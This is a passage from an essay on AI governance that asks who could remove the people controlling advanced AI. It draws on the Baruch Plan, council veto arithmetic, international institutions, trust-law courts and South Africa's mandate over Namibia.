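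The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported by telegram that month. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal only as each stage of international control took effect, while the Soviets wanted the ban before any serious negotiation.

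On 24 July, Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan at a closed meeting. The new Authority would have made decisions by majority vote, and the United States clearly had the majority, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). It had that majority in the final vote on 31 December, when ten of the Commission's 12 members supported the American proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support, the plan had failed by early 1947.

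Stalin might have rejected the Baruch Plan even if it had included a veto. He and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, and their scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that rivals will never think it fair to lock in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers accepted only once each could destroy the other. If they are right, a veto helps reassure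 a weaker rival, but the rival must also believe the deal won't keep it weaker.

Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American report that Baruch adapted, thought the fight over the veto was pointless because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by going to war, whatever the voting rules were. Dismissing an AI trustee would usually be a smaller matter than punishing a great power, though the difference would shrink if the trustee ran a laboratory that its government considered vital to national defence.

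### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Nearly eighty years later, Scher and colleagues built their draft agreement around the veto that Baruch had wanted to limit. Its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected violations. A Coalition Technical Body tracks AI chips and checks how people use them day to day. The Council appoints this body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term that it can renew once.

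The Council can also recall the Director-General, and the article that creates this power lists no grounds. All "proactive" Council decisions, presumably including recall, need consensus, so the effect of a disagreement between the two governments depends on what they are deciding.

| Decision | What happens if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Recalling the Director-General during a term | The Director-General stays |
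| Renewing the Director-General after four years | The Director-General leaves |
| Letting a developer start a training run that needs approval | The run does not start |
| Keeping an emergency rule beyond 30 days | The rule lapses |

If a Director-General secretly favoured China, China could block a recall for four years, but the United States could then refuse a second term. A Director-General who wants to be renewed therefore has a reason to keep both governments happy. That reason disappears in the second term, when neither government can remove the Director-General alone.

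Scher and colleagues also let either government veto any decision of the technical body, so it can stop a bad Director-General from acting without dismissing him. The main exception is an emergency power to tighten or loosen certain rules at once, such as the limit on the size of a training run. The Director-General can use it when waiting would create a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

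A veto is less useful against a Director-General who does too little. The United States could not use one to make him investigate a suspicious data centre in China. But under the draft, both governments also use their own intelligence services to check for violations, so neither relies entirely on the Director-General to find them.

Other countries would have little influence over this. The Council can invite them to its debates and share secret information with them, but they can't vote. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could change the agreement quickly, and left negotiators to decide who else might join. Two governments can settle a dismissal by phone in an afternoon, which no assembly of 193 states could do.

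### A joint project with an American majority

The draft agreement is mainly meant to stop dangerous AI, while other proposals would have an international body build it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would let only a "Multinational AGI Consortium" train models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Scholefield and colleagues also describe Tolga Bilge's plan for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would take over training at 10<sup>23</sup> operations and stop at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

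Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a more detailed proposal for votes in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine democracies would found an organization that hires one or more companies to build AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would get 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would get 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

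Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States can make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing which company builds it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Forethought hopes to get most of the benefits of an international project by giving America's partners real influence over only a few decisions.

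The proposal does not mention a chief executive or any rule for dismissing one. If dismissal counted as an ordinary decision, the United States alone could remove an honest chief executive or protect a dishonest one. If it counted as a major decision, the United States would need the support of five other founders to dismiss someone, but it could still block a dismissal on its own. The same problem applies to the company that builds the AI, which is arguably the real trustee. Ending its contract might be an ordinary decision, but choosing its successor would be a major one, so the United States could create a vacancy that it could not fill alone.

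The limits on American power are also weaker than they look. Companies can buy shares but don't get votes. If they bought the whole 23% on offer and the organization counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, slightly more than two-thirds. That would be enough votes for any major decision, and only the rule about founders would prevent it from making those decisions alone. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves that rule out.

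Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the United States would reject a more equal plan. China could join later, though not as a founder. China's leaders might well see the project the way Boudreaux and colleagues think Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

Forethought's model is Intelsat, which began in 1964 as an international organization to run communications satellites. An American company called COMSAT managed the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some of Europe. In practice, members made most decisions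 unanimously.

Intelsat's members eventually removed COMSAT as manager, although the United States had enough votes to protect it. They could do this because the 1964 agreement was temporary and required the United States to open talks on a permanent one. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and gave Intelsat the management of the system, with a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States had expected to lose ground in the second agreement and accepted this in exchange for a quick start.

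An expiry date can therefore bring about a change that a vote could not. Forethought's AI treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or by 2045 if that comes first. But five years may be too long if AI can improve itself within months. The Americans also needed other countries to host ground stations for their satellites, whereas a government that already controlled superintelligent AI might need much less from its partners and could refuse to give anything up when the talks began.

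### What happens when the council cannot agree

Suppose a council has five members, and all five must agree to remove a trustee. The trustee has broken the trust, but each member has a 20% chance of siding with him, perhaps because he has promised that member early access to new models. If the members decide independently, the chance that all five vote for removal is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so at least one member blocks the removal about 67% of the time.

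The council could instead require all five to agree before a trustee can *continue* in office. If the trustee is honest, but each member has a 20% chance of wanting him gone for private reasons, he loses his job 67% of the time. The United States used this kind of veto in 1996, when it alone blocked a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali.

There are also rules in between, with the same 20% chances of favouritism and hostility.

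| Votes needed to remove the trustee, out of five | Chance that a bad trustee stays | Chance that a good trustee goes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (any member can block removal) | 67% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 1 (any member can end the term) | 0.03% | 67% |

A simple majority keeps both errors fairly low but gives no member a veto. The argument for a small council is that powerful states won't join without a veto.

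Real members would not be equally biased or independent. If the trustee ran an American company, the United States might side with him 80% of the time. With the other four members still at 20%, the chance of a blocked removal would rise to 92%. Allies often vote together, which would lower that chance. Five members who always agreed would act as one and block removal only 20% of the time. A council that chose its trustee unanimously might also avoid candidates whom any member strongly favoured or disliked.

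How often the trustee faces a vote matters too. If an honest trustee needed all five votes every year, and each voter had an independent 20% chance of refusing each time, the trustee would have about a 1% chance of lasting four years. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, renewal comes up only once and needs two votes, so on the same assumptions an honest Director-General would have a 64% chance of winning a second term.

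The choice between these defaults depends on what happens after the trustee leaves. If the council's job is to license training runs, and no run can start without approval, the world can probably manage for a few months without a director. Letting any member end a term then makes sense, because a wrongful removal would do little harm. But if the trustee runs a project that is building the most powerful AI in the world, a sudden vacancy could leave the project in the hands of the staff or whichever government hosts the computers, so a council would need to name a caretaker in advance.

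Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, have votes roughly in line with their financial stakes. Changing those stakes or expelling a member requires 85% of the total vote. The United States has about 16.5%, so it is the only country that can block such a decision alone. In 2010 the members agreed to give China and other emerging economies more votes, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it.

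The IMF's executive board can remove the managing director by a majority of the votes cast, so the 85% rule does not apply and no country has a veto. The United States has accepted this for decades, which suggests that a powerful state may settle for a veto over the rules without demanding one over the person who applies them. An AI council could copy this division. The precedent is imperfect because the United States and Europe have long had an informal understanding that a European runs the IMF and an American runs the World Bank, and because the head of an AI project would have far more power than the head of a lender.

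### What a seat on the council is worth

To block his removal, a trustee would need to win over 65 states in the General Assembly but only one on a small council with vetoes.

Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and have no veto. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that while a poorer country held one of these seats, its aid from the United States rose by 59% and its aid from the UN rose by 8%. A typical developing country received about $16 million a year extra from the United States, or about $45 million in years when the council dealt with major diplomatic events.

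The aid rose when a country joined the council and fell when it left. Friendships between countries rarely start and end with a council term, so the United States probably wasn't just helping countries it already liked. Most of the extra UN money seems to have come through UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has had a lot of influence. Kuziemko and Werker measured aid rather than votes, so their results don't show how often the money changed a decision. But the United States would have had little reason to pay more in the important years if it expected nothing back.

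These sums would not buy the United States or China. A trustee who wanted their protection would have to offer something they value more than money, such as a military advantage or control of a major industry. An AI trustee may be able to offer both, and a government that accepted could honestly describe its veto as a defence of the national interest.

The evidence is more worrying for plans to make the council more representative by adding members. If a small, poor country received a veto along with its seat, a trustee could buy that veto for less than the price of a single data centre and block his own removal. The Security Council's design is better in this respect because its elected members can be outvoted. New members of an AI council should probably have votes but no vetoes.

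### The Manchester Compact

The British government has proposed a new agreement among powerful states, but it would not create a removal power. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

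- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these includes the power to dismiss the people who control AI. The promise that people can "step in" comes closest, but it concerns AI systems that go wrong, not the people in charge of them. The independent experts could find that a company's leaders were ignoring a serious danger, but they could not remove those leaders.

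Other governments have gone a little further. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That month, President Donald Trump told the UN that he rejected international regulation of AI (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

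Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could already keep a power of dismissal out of the Compact. Offering them vetoes might make them more willing to accept such a power, but the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority even after negotiators rewrote the voting rules to suit it.

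## The case for a court

A judge has to give reasons for a decision, while a government with a veto on a council can protect a trustee without explaining why. Before dismissing anyone, the judge hears the trustee's side, tests the evidence and applies a standard set before the dispute began. The losing side can usually appeal. A judge also has less to gain from a dismissal than most of the other candidates for this power, because a judge who dismisses Carl does not get to run the grandchildren's fund.

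Courts have removed the trustees of private trusts for centuries, and the leading test comes from a quarrel over a brewery.

### The welfare of the beneficiaries

Jacob Letterstedt, a Cape Town brewer, died in 1862 and left most of his estate in trust for his daughter. His will named three executors and told them to appoint two people to inspect the accounts twice a year. By 1866 two of the executors had died, leaving the third, a company called the Board of Executors, in sole charge. It ran part of the business through its own directors and chose inspectors who were connected with it. The daughter's lawyers sued over its commissions, and it refunded £21,000 in a settlement. In 1878 she sued again, accusing it of corruption and asking the court to remove it.

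The case ended in 1884, when the Privy Council in London decided *Letterstedt v Broers*. The judges found no proof of corruption, and made the daughter pay her own costs for persisting with the charge. They removed the Board anyway, because their "main guide must be the welfare of the beneficiaries". Judges have to decide whether a trustee would carry out the trust properly if he stayed, and misconduct can show that he would not. In removing the Board, they relied on how far its position had moved from what Letterstedt planned, the hostility between the two sides, and the delicate work still to come.

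They also said that a quarrel is not enough by itself to justify removing a trustee. Otherwise, a beneficiary could get rid of an honest trustee by picking a fight with him. In this case the Board had helped to cause the quarrel by overcharging the estate. Bermuda's Court of Appeal still treats the beneficiaries' welfare as the governing principle, according to *In praise of Schumacher* (Kuhn, 2026).

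This test would suit some AI cases well. Suppose a company's charter promised an independent safety committee, but its outside members left one by one until executives were checking their own work. Even if nobody had broken a rule, a court could find that the arrangement no longer protected the people it was meant for. The drawback is that a court could wrongly remove a trustee who has kept to the trust, though it would be less likely to leave in place one who should go.

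### Governments as fiduciaries for humanity

A judge can read a family trust's deed to find out what the trustee owes and to whom. Governments and international bodies have no such deed, but some legal scholars argue that they owe similar duties.

Eyal Benvenisti made this argument about governments in a 2013 article, "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity". He thinks a government whose decision will affect foreigners should hear them, weigh their interests and explain its decision, though it may still put its own citizens first. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent go further in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that public authority, including that of international bodies, comes from a fiduciary relationship with the people subject to it, so an official who uses public power for private ends acts without authority.

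A court with the power to remove AI trustees would help answer the complaint that humanity never chose them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains that a fiduciary's authority depends on his acting in the beneficiaries' interest and on somebody being able to revoke the arrangement, not on the beneficiaries having chosen him.

A judge reviewing a fiduciary's decision asks whether he used his power for its proper purpose, considered the relevant facts and had no conflict of interest. She does not ask what she would have done in his place. If the head of an AI agency licensed a risky training run after the developer offered him a job, the judge could cancel the licence without deciding whether the run was safe.

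But cancelling a decision leaves the person who made it in office. Both theories deal much more with reviewing decisions than with dismissing people, and neither creates a court. An AI case would have to fit the rules of an existing court, or states would have to set up a new one.

### What the existing courts can do

| Court | Who can bring a case | Whom a ruling binds | Whether it can remove someone |
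|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's Court of Chancery | For a trust, its creator, a beneficiary or another officeholder; for a company's director, the company or a stockholder | The people and companies in the case | Yes, trustees on broad grounds and directors on narrow ones |
| International Court of Justice, in a dispute | States that have accepted its jurisdiction | The states in the case | No, it can only order a state to act |
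| International Court of Justice, in an advisory case | The UN General Assembly, the Security Council and other authorized UN bodies | Nobody, unless a treaty says otherwise | No |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | States, the International Seabed Authority and mining contractors | The parties to the case | No |
| Staff tribunals | Employees of international organizations | The organization | No, but they can set aside a dismissal |

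Delaware's Court of Chancery has the clearest power to remove a trustee. Under the Delaware Code, it can do so on its own initiative for a breach of trust. Even without a breach, it can remove a trustee if circumstances have changed substantially, the trustee is unfit, or hostility threatens the efficient running of the trust. The same section of the code covers people who enforce purpose trusts and people who hold a power to remove trustees, so a Delaware judge could dismiss a negligent guardian as well as the trustee.

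The Delaware Court of Chancery uses this power cautiously. In 2016 a beneficiary named du Pont asked it to replace Wilmington Trust, and the court dismissed the petition without a trial. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, called it a rare decision on removing a trustee and reported that the alleged tensions were not sufficient legal grounds for removal.

Company directors are much better protected. The Delaware Code lets the court remove a director only if a court has already convicted him of a felony connected with his duties or found that he was disloyal to the company. The company or a stockholder must then bring a second case and show that he acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. In a 2012 case, the court seriously doubted that it could remove a director without the earlier judgment, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director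 Removal Statute*.

The public also cannot sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people would benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against everyone else's interests, and in a private company they need 2% of the shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $30 billion. Once a company lists its shares, $2 million worth is enough, and investors can pool their holdings to reach it. Listing Anthropic's shares would therefore let many more people sue. Courts would still defer to the directors, upholding a disinterested and informed decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

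The International Court of Justice could hear from governments that own no stock. But only states can be parties to its disputes, and only if they have consented. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction, so a case against either would need a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. The case would also have to show that the state had broken a legal duty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing irreversible harm. However, the main treaty on the right to life has no clause that sends disputes to this court, so even if they are right, no state can use that treaty to enforce the duty there.

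An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent, and it can lead to people losing their positions even though it is not binding. In 1960 the court advised that an international shipping organization had wrongly kept Liberia and Panama off its safety committee, and the organization replaced the committee the next year. States can also agree in advance to accept an opinion as decisive, as the parties to a 1946 convention on the UN's immunities did for certain disputes.

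The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international tribunal for the law of the sea in Hamburg, is the most obvious model for an AI agency that licenses companies, because companies as well as states can sue there. But the chamber cannot substitute its own discretion for the Seabed Authority's, so a court modeled on it could award damages for a broken contract but could not run the agency. A less familiar rule in the law of the sea convention is closer to a power of removal. If an employee of the Authority has a financial interest in seabed mining or leaks industrial secrets, an affected state or company can have the case sent to a tribunal. If the tribunal recommends dismissal, the Secretary-General must dismiss the employee. The drafters did not specify who would dismiss a Secretary-General who committed the same offense.

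Staff tribunals mainly protect employees from wrongful dismissal. José Bustani, for example, successfully challenged his removal by member states as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Nobody outside an organization can ask its staff tribunal to dismiss an official.

### How The Gambia came to sue Myanmar

Myanmar's military campaign of 2016–17 forced more than 700,000 people, mostly Muslim Rohingya, to flee to Bangladesh, according to The Irish Times' *Myanmar committed acts of genocide against Rohingya minority, top UN court rules* (2026). The Gambia, a West African country that took in none of these refugees, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in November 2019.

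Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury. In July 2022 the judges rejected this by 15 votes to one. They reasoned that all states in the convention share an interest in the others complying with it, so any of them can sue over a breach. Lawyers call a duty that each member owes to all the others *erga omnes partes*. In 1966 the same court had refused to rule on Ethiopia and Liberia's claims over South West Africa because it found that neither had a legal interest of its own.

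If an AI treaty created duties of this kind, Kenya could sue the United States for protecting a dangerous AI trustee, and it would not first have to prove that anyone in Kenya had been harmed. American charity law gives Kenya no such right. But states can stay out of court by joining a treaty with a reservation about the court's jurisdiction. Bangladesh, which received most of the refugees, had joined the Genocide Convention this way, and so had the United States and China. An AI treaty would need to forbid such reservations.

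On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled against Myanmar, the first time it had condemned a state for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). In the court's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges dealt separately with whether The Gambia could request remedies, because a state's right to complain does not settle what it can demand for other people. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). In a statement posted by Velez in *Myanmar* (2026), the International Commission of Jurists insisted that the judgment must still lead to reparations.

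### When the trustee is immune

If states created an international body to hold advanced AI, Kenya could not sue it at the International Court of Justice, because the body would not be a state. National courts usually can't hear such a case either, because international organizations have immunity from lawsuits.

*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* slightly narrowed that immunity. The corporation, part of the World Bank Group, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers and fishermen who said the plant had ruined their land and water sued the corporation in Washington. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that international organizations have the same immunity in American courts as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The villagers lost anyway, because lower courts then found that the conduct their case was based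 on had taken place in India.

An AI body with laboratories in California might find that defence harder to use. But the ruling is about commercial activity, and a judge would be unlikely to treat choosing the body's director as commercial. Member states can also widen or waive an organization's immunity in its charter. If they want a court to be able to dismiss the director, they need to say so there.

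### What a judge would make of "the benefit of humanity"

Even a court with jurisdiction would need a standard for removing a trustee. A modern judge might be as reluctant to decide what benefits humanity as Sir William Grant was to enforce a gift for "benevolence and liberality". For example, a judge who removed a trustee for testing a medical AI too long would be making policy.

Supporters of a court can point out that judges have worked with another vague standard, "the welfare of the beneficiaries", since 1884. But those judges usually dealt with one estate and a few relatives, whose interests they could find out by asking. Supporters have a better answer if the court is given narrower duties to enforce. A charter could require the trustee to stop a training run when a model fails a specified test, report serious incidents within days and hold no stake in a competitor. A judge would not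 need a theory of human welfare to decide whether the trustee had broken those rules.

Any list of specific grounds for removal will miss betrayals its drafters did not foresee. A trustee could follow every rule and still secretly use the AI to help one government spy on the rest. The charter would therefore also need a general ground for removal, perhaps one that requires most of a large panel of judges to agree.

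### Secret evidence and slow judges

The best evidence against an AI trustee may be information that nobody should publish, such as evidence of a model's ability to design weapons. International judges have limited means of obtaining such evidence. When Britain withheld naval orders as secret in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice declined to hold the refusal against it.

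The EU's Court of Justice gave a firmer answer in 2013, in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze after the UN Security Council put him on a terrorism list. It held that judges can examine secret evidence themselves and decide how much to tell the accused. If officials won't let him see the evidence, the judges must decide using only what he has seen. That rule protects an honest trustee from secret accusations, but it could also keep a dishonest one in place if a government refused to release the proof. If the trustee is hiding the evidence, someone else has to collect it. The judges in the Myanmar case could draw on reports from two UN investigative bodies, and an AI court would probably need its own inspectors.

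Courts are also slow. Letterstedt's daughter waited almost six years for her second case to end, and The Gambia waited seven. In the High Court's *Earl Of Yarmouth v Ragley Trust Company Limited* (2025), an English aristocrat's heir gave 58 grounds for removing the trustees of his family's land. The trustees said they would stand down if the judge thought it appropriate, yet the case took nearly 20 months, a period in which an AI could go through several generations.

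Judges can rule faster when the question is narrow. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery determines proper board membership* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a company's board had properly ousted a director. The case went to trial less than three months after the director sued, and the judge ruled that he was still a director. Interim orders can come even sooner. The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya about ten weeks after The Gambia sued.

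### Judges who cannot follow the reasoning

Better procedure could reduce the problems of speed and secrecy, but it might not help with one that Tony Rost raises in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Judicial review assumes that judges can tell whether someone has exceeded his authority. They can follow a central banker's reasoning, or hire an economist who can. But if a trustee acts on plans from an AI far more capable than any human, judges might not understand the plans even with access to every file.

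Rost distinguishes reasoning that no human mind can follow from ordinary secrecy. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program called COMPAS when sentencing criminals, although its maker would not reveal how it worked. Disclosure would have solved that problem, because the program was a simple statistical model, but it would not help with reasoning that humans cannot understand. Rost also argues that such reasoning would make several safeguards fail together. A secretive central bank still has to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can replace its governor, but both checks require overseers who can judge how well the bank has done.

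Courts have long experience overseeing people who know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American judges review expert agencies. They require an agency to consider the evidence and give its real reasons, and they reject justifications made up afterwards. In 1983, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, partly because the regulator had never considered requiring airbags alone. The justices could see that omission without knowing how to design an airbag. Caputo suggests that tools for inspecting an AI's internal reasoning could eventually give courts better evidence of its motives than they get from human officials.

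This reply works only if the stated reasons are the real ones, and a highly capable AI could write excellent reasons for a harmful plan. But Rost's argument is about an AI that holds public authority, and a removal case would usually be about a person. Judges can find out whether that person hid a failed safety test or took money from a rival, however clever the AI is.

The hard case is an honest trustee who follows an AI's advice and cannot explain why it is good. Under *Letterstedt*, judges could remove him without proving the advice wrong, because a trustee who can't account for his decisions can't carry out the trust. Humanity would lose some good plans that way. That loss seems acceptable where a bad plan would be irreversible, but not for, say, the design of a new antibiotic, which doctors can test on patients without understanding how the AI found it.

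### What a founding charter would need

For a court to decide whether to remove an AI trustee, the charter that creates the trustee would have to settle several things before any dispute:

- **Jurisdiction.** It names the court. The trustee and every member state accept that court's authority, with no reservations, and waive immunity for removal cases.
- **Standing.** Any member state can sue without showing an injury of its own. So can an independent enforcer, who can act when governments would rather stay quiet.
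- **Grounds.** It lists specific duties that judges can check, a general duty to humanity, and the loss of any safeguard on which the arrangement depended.
- **Evidence.** The trustee must keep records of important decisions and of the AI advice behind them. Inspectors can see these at any time, and judges may assume the worst if the trustee destroys or withholds them.
- **Timing.** Judges can suspend the trustee within days and must decide on removal within a few months. A caretaker, named in advance, takes over in the meantime.
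- **The order.** It says expressly that the court can dismiss the trustee, and not merely cancel decisions or award damages.
- **The judges.** They serve one long term and cannot seek another, so they have no reason to please whoever would reappoint them.
- **The successor.** Someone other than the court chooses the replacement, so that judges never have to rule on their own appointees, as Hawaii's justices might have.

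## What happened when South Africa was dismissed as trustee of Namibia

The governments that founded the League of Nations in 1919 created trustees for whole peoples but never wrote down how to remove one. When South Africa broke its trust over Namibia, nearly every other state voted to dismiss it, and the International Court of Justice later told it to leave. South Africa stayed in Namibia for more than 23 years after the vote. This is the closest historical test of how to remove an AI trustee, because the beneficiaries could not act for themselves and outsiders dismissed the trustee on their behalf.

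### A "sacred trust of civilisation"

South African troops captured German South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1915. After the war, South Africa wanted to annex it, and several other Allies wanted to keep the German colonies they had taken. US President Woodrow Wilson objected. As a compromise, the Allies created mandates, under which a country would govern a territory on behalf of the League of Nations. The League's founding treaty called the well-being of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received its mandate in December 1920.

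In *Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair* (1950), the British judge compared the arrangement to an English trust. Like Carl with the grandchildren's fund, South Africa had limited control over the property, a legal duty to use it for others, and no right to absorb it into its own estate. But McNair warned international judges to borrow only the principles of private law, not its whole set of rules.

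South Africa had to report to the League's Council every year, and a permanent commission examined the reports. From 1923 the inhabitants could also petition the League, but they had to send their complaints through the South African government. Council decisions required a unanimous vote that included the country under discussion, so in principle South Africa could veto any decision against it. As far as the International Court of Justice knew, no country with a mandate ever used this veto.

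Jan Smuts, the South African general who first proposed the mandate system in 1918, wanted the League to be able to take a mandate away after "flagrant and prolonged abuse", but he was thinking of other territories. In 1946, as prime minister, he asked the United Nations to let South Africa annex South West Africa.

### When the supervisor disappeared

The League dissolved in April 1946. The UN had set up its own trusteeship system, and every other country with a mandate either placed its territory under that system or offered it independence. South Africa did neither. The General Assembly refused to let it annex Namibia, and in July 1949 South Africa stopped sending reports.

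South Africa's lawyers argued that a mandate needs a grantor as well as a holder, so the mandate had ended with the League of Nations and the territory's future was now a domestic matter. By the same reasoning, Carl could have claimed that the grandchildren's money became his when their protector, Joan, died.

When the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice, the judges agreed unanimously that the mandate still existed (*South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status*, 1950). By 12 votes to two, they also held that South Africa still had to send reports and that the UN would now supervise it. They reasoned that South Africa's only right to govern the territory came from the mandate, so it could not keep that right and drop the duties. McNair, one of the two who disagreed about supervision, thought the trust had survived but nobody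 had transferred the League's oversight to the UN.

South Africa ignored the opinion, which did not bind it. UN committees tried to negotiate a compromise until 1959, and even offered supervision no stricter than the League's.

### The case that Ethiopia and Liberia lost

In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa. They wanted a binding judgment that apartheid, its policy of racial separation, broke the trust.

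South Africa objected that the court had no jurisdiction. In December 1962 the judges rejected this objection by eight votes to seven, and in 1965 they spent more than eight months hearing arguments and witnesses. On 18 July 1966 they split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to reject the claims (International Court of Justice, *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*). The judges on the winning side held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. In their view, only the League could have demanded that South Africa carry out the trust, and the League had dissolved 20 years earlier.

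The result depended heavily on which judges sat. The legal scholar William Bishop listed the judges in both rounds, and six of the seven who rejected the claims in 1966 had been on the losing side in 1962. One judge had since died, another was ill, and a third, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, did not take part.

The American judge Philip Jessup called the judgment "completely unfounded in law" in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jessup* (1966). The Chinese judge Wellington Koo thought the majority had relied too heavily on the private law of guardianship and its narrow ideas about who has an interest in a case (*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Wellington Koo*). An AI treaty that copied those ideas could leave its members in Ethiopia's position.

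### The Assembly ends the mandate

Having failed to get a binding judgment, South Africa's opponents turned to the UN General Assembly. On 27 October 1966, about three months after the judgment, the Assembly voted 114 to two to end the mandate. Only South Africa and Portugal voted against, while Britain, France and Malawi abstained. *Question of South West Africa* (1966), the Assembly's resolution, declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations and had in fact disavowed the mandate.

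The Assembly also made the UN itself the successor, putting the territory under the UN's "direct responsibility" until independence. It asked a committee of 14 countries to recommend practical ways of governing the territory, so it dismissed the trustee before anyone knew how to replace it. South Africa rejected the whole resolution as contrary to international law, according to South African History Online's *UN ends SA mandate over South West Africa*. In 1967 the Assembly created a council to run the territory, but South Africa never let the council in.

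South Africa had broken its obligations, but some governments that voted to dismiss it were unsure that the Assembly had the power to do so. The French judge André Gros later counted 24 states that had opposed the resolution or expressed reservations or doubts, and 19 of them had voted for it. Brazil said the legal grounds were doubtful. Israel thought political wisdom might have to come before legal niceties.

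The Assembly could not make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. In March 1969, the Council voted 13 to none to tell South Africa to withdraw immediately. In August, it voted 11 to none to set a deadline of 4 October, which South Africa let pass. In January 1970, it voted 13 to none to declare South Africa's presence illegal. Britain and France abstained in all three votes. That July, the Council asked the International Court of Justice what other states now had to do.

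### A power that nobody had written down

No treaty said that anyone could end a mandate, so South Africa argued that nobody could. The majority in the International Court of Justice's *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971) disagreed. They treated the mandate as a treaty and said that general international law lets one side end a treaty if the other repudiates it or violates a provision essential to its purpose, even if the treaty doesn't mention this right. South Africa had rejected supervision for two decades, so it could not keep the rights that came with the obligations it had disowned.

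South Africa also relied on the League's unanimity rule, under which the League could have dismissed it only if South Africa itself voted in favor. The judges answered that a wrongdoer can be removed without its consent. They held that the UN had inherited the League's role as supervisor and could therefore act on the breach.

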